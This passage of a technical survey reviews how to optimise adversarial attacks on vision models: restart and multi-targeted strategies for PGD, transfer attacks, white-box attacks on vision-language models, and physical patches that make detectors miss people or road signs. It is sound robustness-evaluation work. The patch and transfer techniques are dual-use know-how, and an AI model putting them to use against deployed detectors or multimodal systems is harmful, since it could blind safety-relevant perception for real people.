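A random start changes the pixels a lot but barely changes the model's output. In a linear model with 3,072 inputs whose weights all have magnitude $m$, uniform random noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ typically shifts the output by $\epsilon m\sqrt{3072/3} = 32\,\epsilon m$, because most of the changes cancel. An FGSM step of size $\epsilon$ shifts it 96 times as far. Twenty random starts may therefore have nearly the same logits.

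Tashiro and colleagues choose starting points that differ in their logits. For each restart, the attacker draws a vector $w$ with one random number between $-1$ and 1 for each class. Writing $f(u)$ for the vector of logits at the point $u$, the attacker takes two steps from a random point of the allowed set,

$$u_{k+1} = P\big(u_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_u\,(w\cdot f(u_k)))\big),$$

where $P$ is the projection. These steps tend to raise the logits with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, whichever class is correct. Ordinary PGD then starts from $u_2$. If $w$ happens to favour a particular wrong class, that class may be in the lead when PGD begins, and the margin loss then pursues it.

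On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logits of two starting points for the same image was 6.41 with this method and 0.38 with random starts. Two steps of ordinary PGD raised the random-start distance only to 0.43, because they pushed every start towards similar outputs.

Tashiro and colleagues compared random and diverse starts with equal computation, removing two steps from each PGD run to offset those used for diversification. With 20 restarts, replacing random starts with diverse ones lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10, from 43.5% to 42.3% on ImageNet and from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. The benefit appears only over several restarts. A single diverse start was sometimes worse than a single random one, since a random direction in logit space may lead away from any error.

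On the six defences, 20 diverse starts lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 to 17.0 percentage points more than 20 random starts did. They also changed the ranking, moving the third-placed defence to last and swapping the top two.

This weakens the common check of adding a few random restarts to see whether the conclusions change. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that three random starts raised attack success on vision transformers but did not alter the comparison between two designs. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), the ranking of 20 encoders on a measure based on 10-step PGD was nearly the same with one start as with five (rank correlation above 0.97). Tashiro's six defences would also have passed this check, because their order was exactly the same with one random start as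 with 20.

### Aiming each restart at a different class

An attacker can also change the loss at each restart. The margin loss is the smallest of the differences $z_y - z_t$ between the correct logit and each wrong one. If the logits are linear in the input, so is each difference, and gradient descent on a single difference reaches its minimum over the allowed inputs from any start. The margin loss, however, can still have a separate local minimum for each wrong class.

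The earlier example with rivals A and B has two such valleys. Descent on the margin loss leads to B, the only class that can win, if it starts to the left of about $-0.09$. About 45% of random starts fall there, so at least one of two random starts succeeds about 70% of the time. Descent on $z_y - z_B$ succeeds from every start.

The multi-targeted attack of Gowal and colleagues uses this idea. Each restart minimises

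$$J_t = z_y - z_t$$

for one wrong class $t$, and the next restart takes another class. The attack still counts any wrong answer as a success. With $C$ classes, $C-1$ restarts are enough to find an adversarial input if one exists, provided that the logits are linear over the allowed set and each run reaches its minimum.

Gowal and colleagues tested two random restarts with the margin loss on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. The attack found an error for 96.16% of the inputs that had one, but for only 92.39% when the allowed perturbation could reach just one of the two wrong classes. This weakness matters most for robust classifiers, the models testers most want to measure, because they tend to have few wrong classes within reach.

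Changing the loss can help more than changing the start. Each new random start has the same chance of success as the last, but a new loss changes which starts succeed. An image that only one start in 1,000 breaks under the margin loss may break from almost every start under a loss aimed at a well-chosen target class.

On real networks, the multi-targeted attack's advantage over PGD depends on how linear the network is near the test images. With 180,000 gradient calls per image for each attack, the multi-targeted attack left 44.05% accuracy on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, and tuned PGD left 44.51%. On a CIFAR-10 network by Zhang and colleagues, they left 53.07% and 53.70%. At that point, more random restarts barely helped PGD on any of the CIFAR-10 networks tested. On Mądry's MNIST network, PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43% for the multi-targeted attack.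 Gowal and colleagues found that this network is far from linear near its test images, and concluded that the number of restarts matters more there than the choice of loss.

Qin and colleagues report larger gains, of 0.9 to 5.5 points on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, but their multi-targeted attack ran against every class, so it probably used more gradient calls than the untargeted one. The computation grows with the number of classes. They left the attack out of their ImageNet tests because going through 1,000 labels could take several days on 50 graphics processors. A faster version targets only the wrong classes with the highest logits. On three ImageNet networks, Gowal and colleagues found that two target classes were enough to beat PGD with the same number of gradient calls.

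### Warm restarts of the step size

*SGDR* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2016) introduced cosine warm restarts for training networks. In each cycle, the step size follows a cosine schedule like the one described earlier, but falls from a chosen maximum to a chosen minimum. It returns to the maximum at the start of the next cycle. This jump often makes the loss worse for a while, so the last point is not always the best one to keep.

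The two-valley function $J(t) = (4t^2-1)^2 - 0.4t$ shows how this could free a stalled attack. If a run has settled at $t = -0.5$, in the valley where the model is still right, the slope is slightly negative, so a sign step of length $\epsilon$ leads to 0.5, where the model is wrong. A step shorter than about $0.47\epsilon$ would not get past the ridge between the valleys. If the run had settled at $-0.48$, on the other side of the valley floor, the slope would be positive and the long step would go the other way, ending at the limit, $-1$. The restart can therefore free the run, but whether it does depends on details that the attacker does not control.

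The idea that warm restarts escape local optima also comes from network training. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) points out that Loshchilov and Hutter did not claim to have observed this.

### Warm restarts combined with Nesterov momentum

*Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism* (Li, 2021) applies cosine warm restarts to image perturbations. Each cycle runs PGD with Nesterov momentum, starting from the previous cycle's output. Li's update uses the current and previous gradients to estimate the information that Nesterov momentum usually gets from the gradient at a look-ahead point. The usual Nesterov update also needs only one gradient per step, although Li presents the change as reducing computation. Li says that the momentum and the periodic increase in step size both help the attack avoid local optima.

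In the first experiment, Li attacked two undefended networks and compared the attack with five steps of PGD, each of length $\epsilon/5$. On a CIFAR-10 network with $\epsilon = 0.05$, the success rate was 89.19% for PGD and 94.12% for Li's attack. The two attacks took almost the same time, which suggests that Li's also used about five gradient calls. Li's cycles start at two steps and do not get shorter, so five calls would allow at most two complete cycles. The gain is therefore more likely to come from the momentum and the different step sizes than from repeated restarts.

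The second experiment tested 13 defended CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with $\epsilon = 8/255$. On average, the networks misclassified 42.4% of the images under PGD and 46.3% under Li's attack. Li describes this difference of 3.9 percentage points as 9.27% higher, which is a relative increase. The median gain was 2.4 points, and two networks account for almost half of the total gain.

It is unclear whether the competing attacks had equal computation, because Li gives only an upper limit, an average of fewer than 100 gradient calls per image, and not the number each attack used. The comparison also omits PGD with several random starts, Auto-PGD, and versions of Li's attack without momentum or without warm restarts.

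In the pseudocode, each cycle projects onto the range of $\epsilon$ around its own input, which is the previous cycle's output, so the total change could exceed $\epsilon$. Li states that all changes stayed within the budget, so the code may have differed from the pseudocode.

The experiments therefore show that the combined attack beat the chosen baselines, but they do not test the claim about local optima. Li reports no attack losses and nothing else that would show whether successive cycles ended in different optima. A direct test would run two attacks with the same starting points, momentum and number of gradient calls, one using a single long cosine decay and the other using several cycles. It would then count the images on which only the cyclic attack succeeds, and check whether $J$ rises on the way from the end of one cycle to the end of the next.

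### One long run or many short ones

An attacker with a budget of $B$ gradient calls can make $B/K$ runs of $K$ steps each. If each run breaks an image with probability $q(K)$, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-q(K))^{B/K}$. Suppose the budget is 200 calls and one 200-step run succeeds 30% of the time. If a 20-step run succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten succeeds 65% of the time, so the short runs are much better. If a 20-step run succeeds only 1% of the time, that chance falls to 10%, and the long run is better.

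The best way to divide computation between steps and restarts varies between images. Doldo and colleagues found that most successful attacks need only a few steps, which favours short runs, but that some images take thousands. They report that on ImageNet, PGD with a fixed step size typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy measured by RobustBench's ensemble of attacks. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the loss, optimiser and step size with a single start, then using the remaining computation for restarts.

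Results on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network show how much the type of restart matters compared with the number of gradient calls. Gowal and colleagues measured the attacks that used 200 and 180,000 calls per image, and Tashiro and colleagues measured those that used 400 and 3,000.

| Attack | Steps × runs | Gradient calls | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned PGD, random starts | 20 × 10 | 200 | 45.18% |
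| PGD, random starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 46.06% |
| PGD, diverse starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 44.45% |
| Tuned PGD, diverse starts | 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 44.00% |
| Tuned PGD, random starts | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| Multi-targeted | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.05% |

Increasing tuned PGD's calls 900-fold, to 180,000, gained only 0.67 points. With diverse starts, 400 calls were enough to do slightly better than that, and 3,000 calls did about as well as the multi-targeted attack. Diverse starts and changing targets may both work because they send different runs towards different wrong classes.

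On Mądry's MNIST network, tuned PGD with diverse starts still took a million calls per image to reduce accuracy to 88.13%, compared with 88.21% for random starts after 1.8 million calls.

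## Success on the known model and success on other models

So far, nearly every test of a step size, update rule or restart has measured the attack's success on the model used to compute its gradients. Many papers that propose a better optimiser instead compute gradients on one model and report how often the resulting images fool another. A higher success rate on the second model does not show that the optimiser is better at finding adversarial images for the first, and some choices raise one success rate while lowering the other.

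### Measuring transfer

In papers on transfer, the surrogate is the model that supplies the gradients, and the victim is the model the attacker wants to fool. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines the transfer success rate as the share of adversarial images that the victim misclassifies, which includes images it would get wrong anyway. In the paper's benchmark, one adversarially trained victim misclassified 40.0% of the images under FGSM and 40.6% under a ten-step attack with momentum, so ordinary errors probably make up much of both figures.

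The usual baseline is I-FGSM, which is PGD started at the original image with a fixed step of $\epsilon/T$ for $T$ iterations. Wang and colleagues computed gradients on a ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, with $\epsilon = 16/255$ and ten iterations. I-FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images, while FGSM fooled it on 49.2%. FGSM did better on a different classifier, Inception-v3, fooling it on 32.8% of the images compared with 17.7% for I-FGSM. GRA, an attack that also uses gradients from points near the image, fooled the ResNet-50 on 97.5% and Inception-v3 on 81.9%.

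A function of one variable shows how transfer can fall while the search on the known model keeps improving. Let the attack losses of the known model A and another model B be

$$J_A(t) = (t-0.9)^2 - 0.4, \qquad J_B(t) = (t-0.5)^2 - 0.05,$$

where each model errs if its own loss is negative. With sign steps of 0.1 from $t = 0$, both models err from the third step to the seventh. At the eighth step B is right again, although $J_A$ continues to fall until the ninth. If the attacker instead starts with a step of 0.25 and halves it every time, the run approaches 0.5 and goes no further. Both models then err, but $J_A$ is only $-0.24$, well above its minimum of $-0.4$. Here the shrinking step improves transfer by keeping the run from reaching A's minimum.

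### The fall from 37.1% to 15.5%

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, showed early on that the two measures can conflict. They computed gradients on each of four ImageNet models and tested the resulting images on six others. I-FGSM beat FGSM on all four known models but transferred worse in 22 of the 24 pairs. They explained that I-FGSM easily falls into poor local optima and "overfits" the known model, much as a network can memorise its training data. These are different problems, because a poor optimum means the attack optimised badly on the known model, while overfitting means it optimised well but relied on features that other models lack.

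Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *The Power of Decaying Steps* that transfer falls sharply as the number of iterations grows. With gradients from a ResNet-50 and $\epsilon = 16/255$, I-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 37.1% of the images with 2 iterations but only 15.5% with 20. They conclude that sign-based attacks overshoot or oscillate because their steps do not shrink.

However, the step size probably changed with the number of iterations. By the paper's definition of I-FGSM, a run of 2 iterations takes steps of 8/255 and a run of 20 takes steps of 0.8/255. If the figure instead followed a single 20-iteration run, no pixel would have changed by more than 1.6/255 after two steps, which makes a success rate of 37.1% implausible. If the step size was $\epsilon/T$, the longer runs took much shorter steps and should have oscillated over a smaller range, so overshooting is an unlikely cause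 of the fall.

The size of the final perturbation may also have mattered. With a step of $\epsilon/T$, a pixel reaches its limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every iteration. If the signs were unrelated, the typical change would be $\epsilon/\sqrt{T}$, or $0.71\epsilon$ for 2 iterations and $0.22\epsilon$ for 20. Real gradient signs are more consistent than that, so the difference would be smaller, but the 20-iteration run may still have changed the image less.

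### Monotonically decreasing steps

Tao's group bases its diagnosis on another way of writing the sign update. If $g_i$ is the gradient of $J$ for one input value, then

$$z_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = z_i - \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\,g_i .$$

A sign step is a gradient step with a separate step size, $\alpha/|g_i|$, for each input value. *Adapting Step-size* (2023) described FGSM, I-FGSM and the momentum version in this way. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a gradient of 0.5 gives a step size of 0.02, and a gradient of 0.001 gives a step size of 10. The step size grows as the gradient shrinks near a minimum, whereas classical convergence proofs require it to decrease. The input value still moves by 0.01 in both cases, so describing the step this way does not change the attack.

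The proposed remedy, monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise steps (MDCS), never lets this step size increase. Applied to the momentum attack MI-FGSM, it replaces the sign of the momentum $m_k$ with

$$d_{k,i} = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{|m_{k,i}|},\ d_{k-1,i}\right), \qquad z_{k+1} = P\big(z_k - \alpha_k\,d_k \odot m_k\big),$$

where $d_{0,i} = 1$ and $P$ is the projection. Suppose the momentum for one pixel is 2, then 4, then 1. The sign update moves the pixel by $\alpha$ each time. With MDCS, $d$ is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the pixel moves by $\alpha$, $\alpha$ and $\alpha/4$. Only $d$ has to decrease, and the pixel would again move by $\alpha$ if its momentum returned to 4.

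The printed algorithm cannot have produced the reported results. It scales each gradient so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1. An image with 150,528 colour values then has momentum entries of around $10^{-5}$, so $d$ stays at 1 and the image barely changes. The experiments probably used a mean absolute value of 1 instead.

### What the theorem guarantees

The convergence theorem assumes that the loss the attacker maximises is concave over the allowed set, which makes $J = -L$ convex. It also assumes bounded gradients, a step size $\alpha_k = \gamma/\sqrt{k}$, and a momentum weight that decays as $\beta\lambda^{k-1}$. Under these conditions,

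$$J(\bar z_T) - \min_z J(z) \le \frac{C}{\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \bar z_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} z_k ,$$

for some constant $C$.

Tao and colleagues call the concavity assumption mild because the allowed set is small and an adversarial example has a higher $L$ than the original image, but neither fact implies concavity. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments by Mądry's group also contradict the assumption. In those experiments, $J$ rose towards the middle of the line between two end points, which a convex function cannot do if the ends are about equally low.

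Even if $J$ were convex, the theorem would not cover the attack in the experiments. It bounds the loss at the average of all points, whereas the attack returns the last one. The experiments also use a constant step size within each run, $\alpha_k = \epsilon\gamma/T$, instead of $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$. They set $\lambda = 0.999$, so the factor $1/(1-\lambda)^2$ in one term of the bound is one million. Even divided by the ten iterations, that term is far too large for the bound to be informative. Above all, the theorem concerns only the known model, so it cannot explain an improvement on another model.

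### Non-convergence or overfitting

A tester can separate the two explanations by recording $J$ on both models for the same images as the number of iterations grows. If poor convergence causes the fall in transfer, $J$ on the known model should fluctuate or stop falling in the runs that transfer badly. If overfitting causes it, $J$ should keep falling on the known model while it rises on the other. The perturbations should also be equally large, because a difference in size could itself affect transfer.

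Tao's group made part of this measurement in the supplement, where they track the loss on the ResNet-50 and on a second network, a Visformer. They conclude that I-FGSM and MI-FGSM overfit, and add that falling transfer "typically indicates overfitting". This competes with the explanation in the main paper, which is failure to converge.

Other evidence favours overfitting as the explanation. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested targeted attacks with a budget of 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. Transfer was best with a step of about 15, which is far too long to settle at a minimum. With a step of 5, more iterations made transfer worse. In the 2026 paper's comparison, AutoAttack, which includes the adaptive steps of Auto-PGD, transferred worse than I-FGSM to all six other models. If better convergence improved transfer, we would expect the opposite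 results.

However, more iterations do not always reduce transfer. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) found that going from 10 to 50 iterations raised average success on undefended models by 6.9%. On defended models, one of its attacks first improved and then got worse. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested targeted attacks on six commercial models that process both images and text. Mean success rose from 69.5% at 100 iterations to 85.5% at 300, then fell to 82.5% at 400 and was 84.5% at 500. For semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) reports that simply raising the number of PGD iterations to 40 made transfer worse, and attributes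 this to overfitting.

The step size can change the result for a given number of iterations. *BlackboxBench* (2023) found that several momentum attacks did best with 10 iterations, but could match or beat that result with 50 if the step size was adjusted gradually or momentum was removed. MDCS may therefore improve transfer for reasons unrelated to convergence. Its experiments choose $\gamma$ between 2 and 4, so a pixel can move two to four times as far per iteration as under MI-FGSM, which keeps its standard step of $\epsilon/T$. A fair test would give MI-FGSM the same range of step sizes and compare transfer at equal values of $J$ on the known model, to show whether MDCS finds better perturbations or only stops at a different value of $J$.

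### Gains from AdaGrad and Adam

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, had earlier replaced the sign with AdaGrad, an update rule that divides each gradient entry by the root mean square of all its past values:

$$z_{k+1} = P\!\left(z_k - \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{k}}\,\frac{g_k}{\sqrt{v_k}}\right), \qquad v_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g_j^2 .$$

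The paper's second attack, AdaMI, divides the momentum by the square root of a running average of squared momentum. All operations apply to each input value separately. If the average keeps only the latest value, AdaMI becomes MI-FGSM. The paper also proves convergence for AdaMI, again for convex $J$ and the average point.

An older attack, AI-FGM, combines Adam's direction with a step that shrinks to about a third of its initial length over ten iterations. Yin, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020). It still transferred worse as the number of iterations grew from 1 to 20, while success on the known model stayed near 100%. Shrinking steps therefore do not necessarily prevent the fall in transfer, which Yin and colleagues also attribute to overfitting.

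The table shows each attack's percentage-point gain over its baseline in the main single-model comparison of its paper. In these comparisons, the gradients come from one undefended ImageNet classifier at a time.

| Attack | Baseline | Gain on the known model | Gain on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDCS with momentum | MI-FGSM | 0 | 0.2 to 7.8 |
| AdaGrad | I-FGSM | 0.2 | 0.1 to 3.5 |
| AdaMI | MI-FGSM | 0 | 0.4 to 4.3 |
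| AI-FGM | MI-FGSM | 0 | 1.1 to 6.4 |

The baselines already succeeded on at least 99.5% of the images on the known models, so these experiments could show almost no improvement in white-box search. The gains on other models were not entirely consistent. In separate tests against defences, adding MDCS to MI-FGSM lowered its success on one defended model from 17.4% to 16.2%, and AdaGrad did 0.3 points worse than I-FGSM on one adversarially trained model. Adding MDCS to a stronger attack, MEF, lowered its success on one vision transformer from 65.3% to 58.7%. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a different Adam variant, AI-FGTM, averaged 36.3% over 13 models and defences, below MI-FGSM's 38.3%.

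AdaMI's gain may partly come from larger changes to the image. Its Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of the altered images differ from those of the originals, was 34.6, compared with 30.3 for MI-FGSM.

The 2025 paper also reports unsaturated white-box results. When the attack used the combined logits of three models, AdaGrad's success rate on those models was 2.3 to 3.6 points higher than I-FGSM's, and AdaMI's was 0.7 to 3.1 points higher than MI-FGSM's. On three models outside the ensemble, the gains were 0.9 to 2.0 points for AdaGrad and 0 to 2.8 for AdaMI. AdaMI also lowered the attack loss faster than MI-FGSM.

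Both papers by Tao's group report white-box attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM, two models that answer questions about images. Some prompts also included the text that software had extracted from the image. The table shows accuracy after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Model and prompt | No attack | MI-FGSM | MDCS with momentum | AdaMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, question only | 47.3% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 18.5% |
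| LLaVA-1.5, with image text | 58.5% | 37.2% | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| PrismVLM, question only | 56.9% | 26.0% | 22.8% | 21.5% |
| PrismVLM, with image text | 61.9% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 24.5% |

These results are the best evidence in either paper that the new rules search a known model better. The baseline figures are identical in the two papers, so the results are probably comparable. The older AdaMI beats MDCS in all four rows, but the 2026 paper does not include AdaMI in its comparison. The evidence is limited because, in both papers, a parameter of the new attack was tuned while the baselines kept their standard settings. Neither paper computes gradients on an adversarially trained classifier, which is the usual test for white-box attacks.

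Tao and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that transfer also depends on factors other than optimisation, such as the choice of loss, and they describe AdaMI as particularly suitable for white-box attacks.

### Reading a transfer table

White-box success appears only in the column for the model that supplied the gradients, which many papers mark with an asterisk or grey shading. If every attack scores near 100% in that column, the table doesn't show which is strongest as a white-box attack, however much they differ in other columns. Testing them with a smaller budget or on a more robust model, or comparing their final attack loss, might reveal a difference.

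The other columns measure transfer. They compare optimisers fairly only if the attacks had similar perturbation sizes, equally careful tuning and the same computing time. *SoK* (2023), a study of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, recommends running each attack until its success rate levels off and comparing attacks at equal run time, not at an equal number of iterations. If transfer peaks and then falls, the reader needs to see transfer success across all iterations, because a comparison at a single iteration count may favour whichever attack peaks there.

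## Optimising adversarial patches

A patch usually has to work in scenes the attacker has never seen, whereas a small perturbation only has to fool the model on one image. The attacker therefore minimises the average attack loss over many scenes, but can only estimate that average from a sample. Sampling adds noise to every gradient, so the learning rate (the usual name for the step size in work on patches) affects how much that noise disturbs the patch as well as how far each step moves it.

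### The expectation over transformations

Brown and colleagues' objective from 2017, restated as a minimisation, is

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\,J(A(p,x,l,t))\,\big].$$

Here $p$ is the patch, and $x$, $l$ and $t$ are a random image, position and transformation, such as rotation or resizing. The function $A$ transforms the patch and pastes it into the image. Brown's group wanted the classifier to choose one particular class, so their $J$ is the cross-entropy for that class.

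Many later attacks target object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and score each box. To hide objects, *IPG* (Lee, Na et al., 2025) uses the same expectation with the highest box score in the image as $J$. Only the top-scoring box then contributes to the gradient. The margin loss has a similar weakness because it uses only the leading wrong class. *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen et al., 2022) minimises the average confidence instead.

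One patch for all scenes can never reach a lower average loss than a separate patch for each scene:

$$\min_p\, \mathbb{E}[J] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min_p J\big].$$

Patches optimised for individual objects can be much more effective than one patch shared by a whole class. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of 14,651 road signs in street photographs, with software that renders a patch on each sign at the right angle and in the right light. On three detectors with adversarial training, a patch shared by all signs of a class made the detectors miss or misclassify 5.1%, 17.7% and 0.1% of the signs. Patches optimised for individual signs raised these figures to 16.0%, 28.2% and 2.7%, although each run had only 100 steps instead of 1,000.

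The choice of transformations also affects how often a patch succeeds. Hingun and colleagues optimised and tested patches on drawings of signs pasted into random backgrounds, where a ten-inch patch succeeded on 73.1% of signs against an ordinary detector, Faster R-CNN. On the realistic version of the benchmark, it succeeded on 39.2%. Lighting explains part of the difference. Leaving out the lighting adjustment in the test raised the success rate by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and by 23 on a second detector, YOLOF.

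### One update of a patch

Each update of the patch has five steps.

1. Draw a batch of images, with a random position and transformation for each.
2. Transform the patch and paste it into every image.
3. Run the model and compute $J$ for each image.
4. Backpropagate to the altered images, keep the part of each gradient that lies under the patch, and undo the transformation to find out which patch pixel each entry belongs to.
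5. Average the results over the batch, update the patch and clip its values to the range from 0 to 1.

Hingun's group write the pasting step as follows, with $G$ for the change of geometry, $c$ and $b$ for contrast and brightness, and $m$ for the mask:

$$x' = G(m)\odot G(c\,p+b) + (1-G(m))\odot x .$$

For a given image, $G$ only moves and mixes pixel values, so it is linear. By the chain rule, the gradient for the patch is

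$$\nabla_p J = c\,G^{\top}\big(G(m)\odot\nabla_{x'}J\big),$$

where $G^{\top}$ sends each image pixel's gradient back to the patch pixels it came from. The factor $c$ means that a dim, low-contrast scene has less influence on the patch than a bright one.

Suppose a patch has two pixels, both at 0.5, and the batch has two images. The first image shows the patch upright with contrast 0.8, and its gradient under the patch is $(-1,\ 0.5)$. Multiplying by the contrast gives a gradient of $(-0.8,\ 0.4)$ for the patch itself. The second image shows the patch upside down with contrast 0.5, and its gradient is $(-0.6,\ -1)$. Multiplying by the contrast and swapping the two entries to turn the patch upright gives $(-0.5,\ -0.3)$. The average is $(-0.65,\ 0.05)$, so a sign step of 0.01 against the gradient changes the patch to $(0.51,\ 0.49)$. The two patch gradients have the same sign for the first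 pixel but opposite signs for the second, and one more image like the second would have reversed the second pixel's step.

Shrinking the patch can leave many of its pixels without a gradient. Huang's patches are 300 by 300 pixels, and the detector's input is 416 by 416. If a person fills the height of the image and the patch is a fifth of that height, the patch shrinks to about 83 by 83 pixels, so each image pixel corresponds to about 13 patch pixels. Plain bilinear interpolation, a common way to resize images, computes each image pixel from only four patch pixels. At least two thirds of the patch would then receive no gradient from that image. Random sizes and positions help because they change which patch pixels receive a gradient.

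### Noise from sampling

Huang and colleagues optimise their patch on 614 photographs of people in batches of eight, which makes about 77 updates per epoch (one pass through the data). Each update follows the average gradient over eight photographs, which may differ considerably from the average over all possible scenes.

Suppose the gradient for one patch pixel has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across scenes. The average over eight scenes has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{8}\approx 0.35$. If the noise is roughly normal, this average has the wrong sign 39% of the time, and even an average over 100 scenes has the wrong sign 16% of the time. Updating the pixel by the sign of each batch's average gradient therefore makes slow progress.

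Momentum reduces gradient noise by averaging over successive batches. When the true gradient is steady, Adam's usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$ reduces noise as much as making the batch 19 times as large. In the example, this lowers the share of wrong signs from 39% to about 11%. An attack on a single image usually has no such noise, so the evidence on Adam from small perturbations may not apply to patches.

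Noise also keeps the patch from settling. Let $J = \tfrac12(p-a)^2$ for one pixel, where the best value $a$ varies between scenes with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the attacker uses one scene per update and multiplies the raw gradient by the learning rate $\alpha$, the pixel ends up fluctuating around the average of $a$ with variance

$$\frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2}{2-\alpha}.$$

The iterate's typical distance from the best value is $0.23\sigma$ for a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $0.07\sigma$ for $\alpha = 0.01$. In both cases the loss levels off even though the run is not in a poor minimum. The remedy is to lower the learning rate, which averages over more scenes. The cycle detection described earlier cannot recognise this stall because new random scenes prevent the run from repeating exactly.

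A patch optimised on few images can also overfit them and do badly on new ones, even when the attacker knows the model's weights. Huang's group tried to prevent this by adding three more sources of randomness. They altered the images slightly, randomly disturbed some of the detector's internal layers, and covered a random square of the patch, up to 16% of its area, before most updates. They measured the detector's mean average precision (mAP), which summarises how well it finds and labels objects. The detector's own output on unaltered images counted as 100%, and a lower mAP means a stronger attack.

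On new images, the mAP of the attacked detector, YOLOv5, was 13.39% without these additions. Covering part of the patch lowered it to 6.80% and disturbing the layers lowered it to 12.54%, but altering the images raised it to 18.47%. Using all three together lowered it to 1.37%. However, it is unclear which method produced the 13.39%, because Huang and colleagues attribute it to their improved baseline in one place and to AdvPatch, the 2019 method by Thys and colleagues on which they built, in another. The gains may therefore include the effect of two other changes, a new schedule and a smaller patch.

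Extra randomness does not always matter. When Hingun and colleagues added random colour changes or noise while optimising patches, Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% to 16.1% of the signs, compared with 15.4% when they added neither.

### Smoothness and printable colours

A patch that minimises only the attack loss often consists of fine, noisy detail. Cameras and printers blur such detail, and so does resizing, which mixes neighbouring colours. Attackers therefore add a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, called total variation:

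$$V(p) = \sum_{\text{pixels}}\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2},$$

where $d_1$ is the difference between a pixel and its neighbour on the right, and $d_2$ the difference between it and the one below.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, minimise $J + 2.5\,V$, using the weight of 2.5 that Thys and colleagues found by experiment. The weight probably applies to $V$ averaged over pixels, not to the printed sum. For a patch of 300 by 300 pixels, differences of 0.01 between neighbouring pixels would make the sum about 1,270, which would far outweigh a detection score that cannot exceed 1.

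Adding a smoothness penalty to the attack loss changes which patch is optimal. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the attack loss $(p_1-1)^2 + p_2^2$, which is zero at $(1,\ 0)$, and the attacker adds the penalty $w\,|p_1-p_2|$. For $w = 0.4$, the best patch is $(0.8,\ 0.2)$, with an attack loss of 0.08. For $w \ge 1$, the best patch is uniform, $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, with an attack loss of 0.5. A run that ends at this uniform patch has minimised the full objective, so changing the optimiser would not help. An attacker who suspects that a run has stalled should therefore record the attack loss and the penalties separately.

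Bagley's group also restrict the patch more directly by dividing it into single-colour regions whose boundaries can change during optimisation. The gradient for a region's colour is the sum of its pixels' gradients, so much of the noise in the individual gradients cancels out.

A printability penalty can create new local minima. A common version adds, for each pixel, the distance to the nearest colour the printer can reproduce. Suppose a printer can produce only the values 0.2 and 0.8, and one pixel has the objective

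$$-0.3\,p + 0.5\,\min(|p-0.2|,\ |p-0.8|).$$

The attack loss always falls as the pixel gets brighter, and the objective is lower at 0.8 ($-0.24$) than at 0.2 ($-0.06$). Just above 0.2, however, the penalty rises faster than the attack loss falls, so a pixel that starts below 0.5 ends at 0.2 unless a step carries it past 0.5. Because the penalty creates this local minimum, the attacker can avoid it by adding the penalty only late in the run, or by trying other starting patches.

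Bagley and colleagues omit this penalty because they display their patches on a screen. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) combines a smoothness penalty with one for invalid colours.

### Choosing the position

Brown's objective averages over positions so that the patch works almost anywhere. An attacker who controls the position can instead search for the best one. Gradients help little with this search because they measure the effect of moving the patch by a pixel or so, which can't be used to find a better position on the other side of the image.

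Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, aim for a patch that people do not notice, and choose its position before they optimise it. For each pixel, they compute $h$, its importance to the model's current answer, using a gradient-based heat map, and $s$, the eye's sensitivity to changes there. They then place the patch where the sum of $h/s$ over its area is largest. Sensitivity is low where neighbouring colours vary a lot, since texture conceals changes. A pixel with $h = 0.3$ and $s = 2$ adds 0.15 to the sum, while one with $h = 0.8$ and $s = 10$ adds only 0.08.

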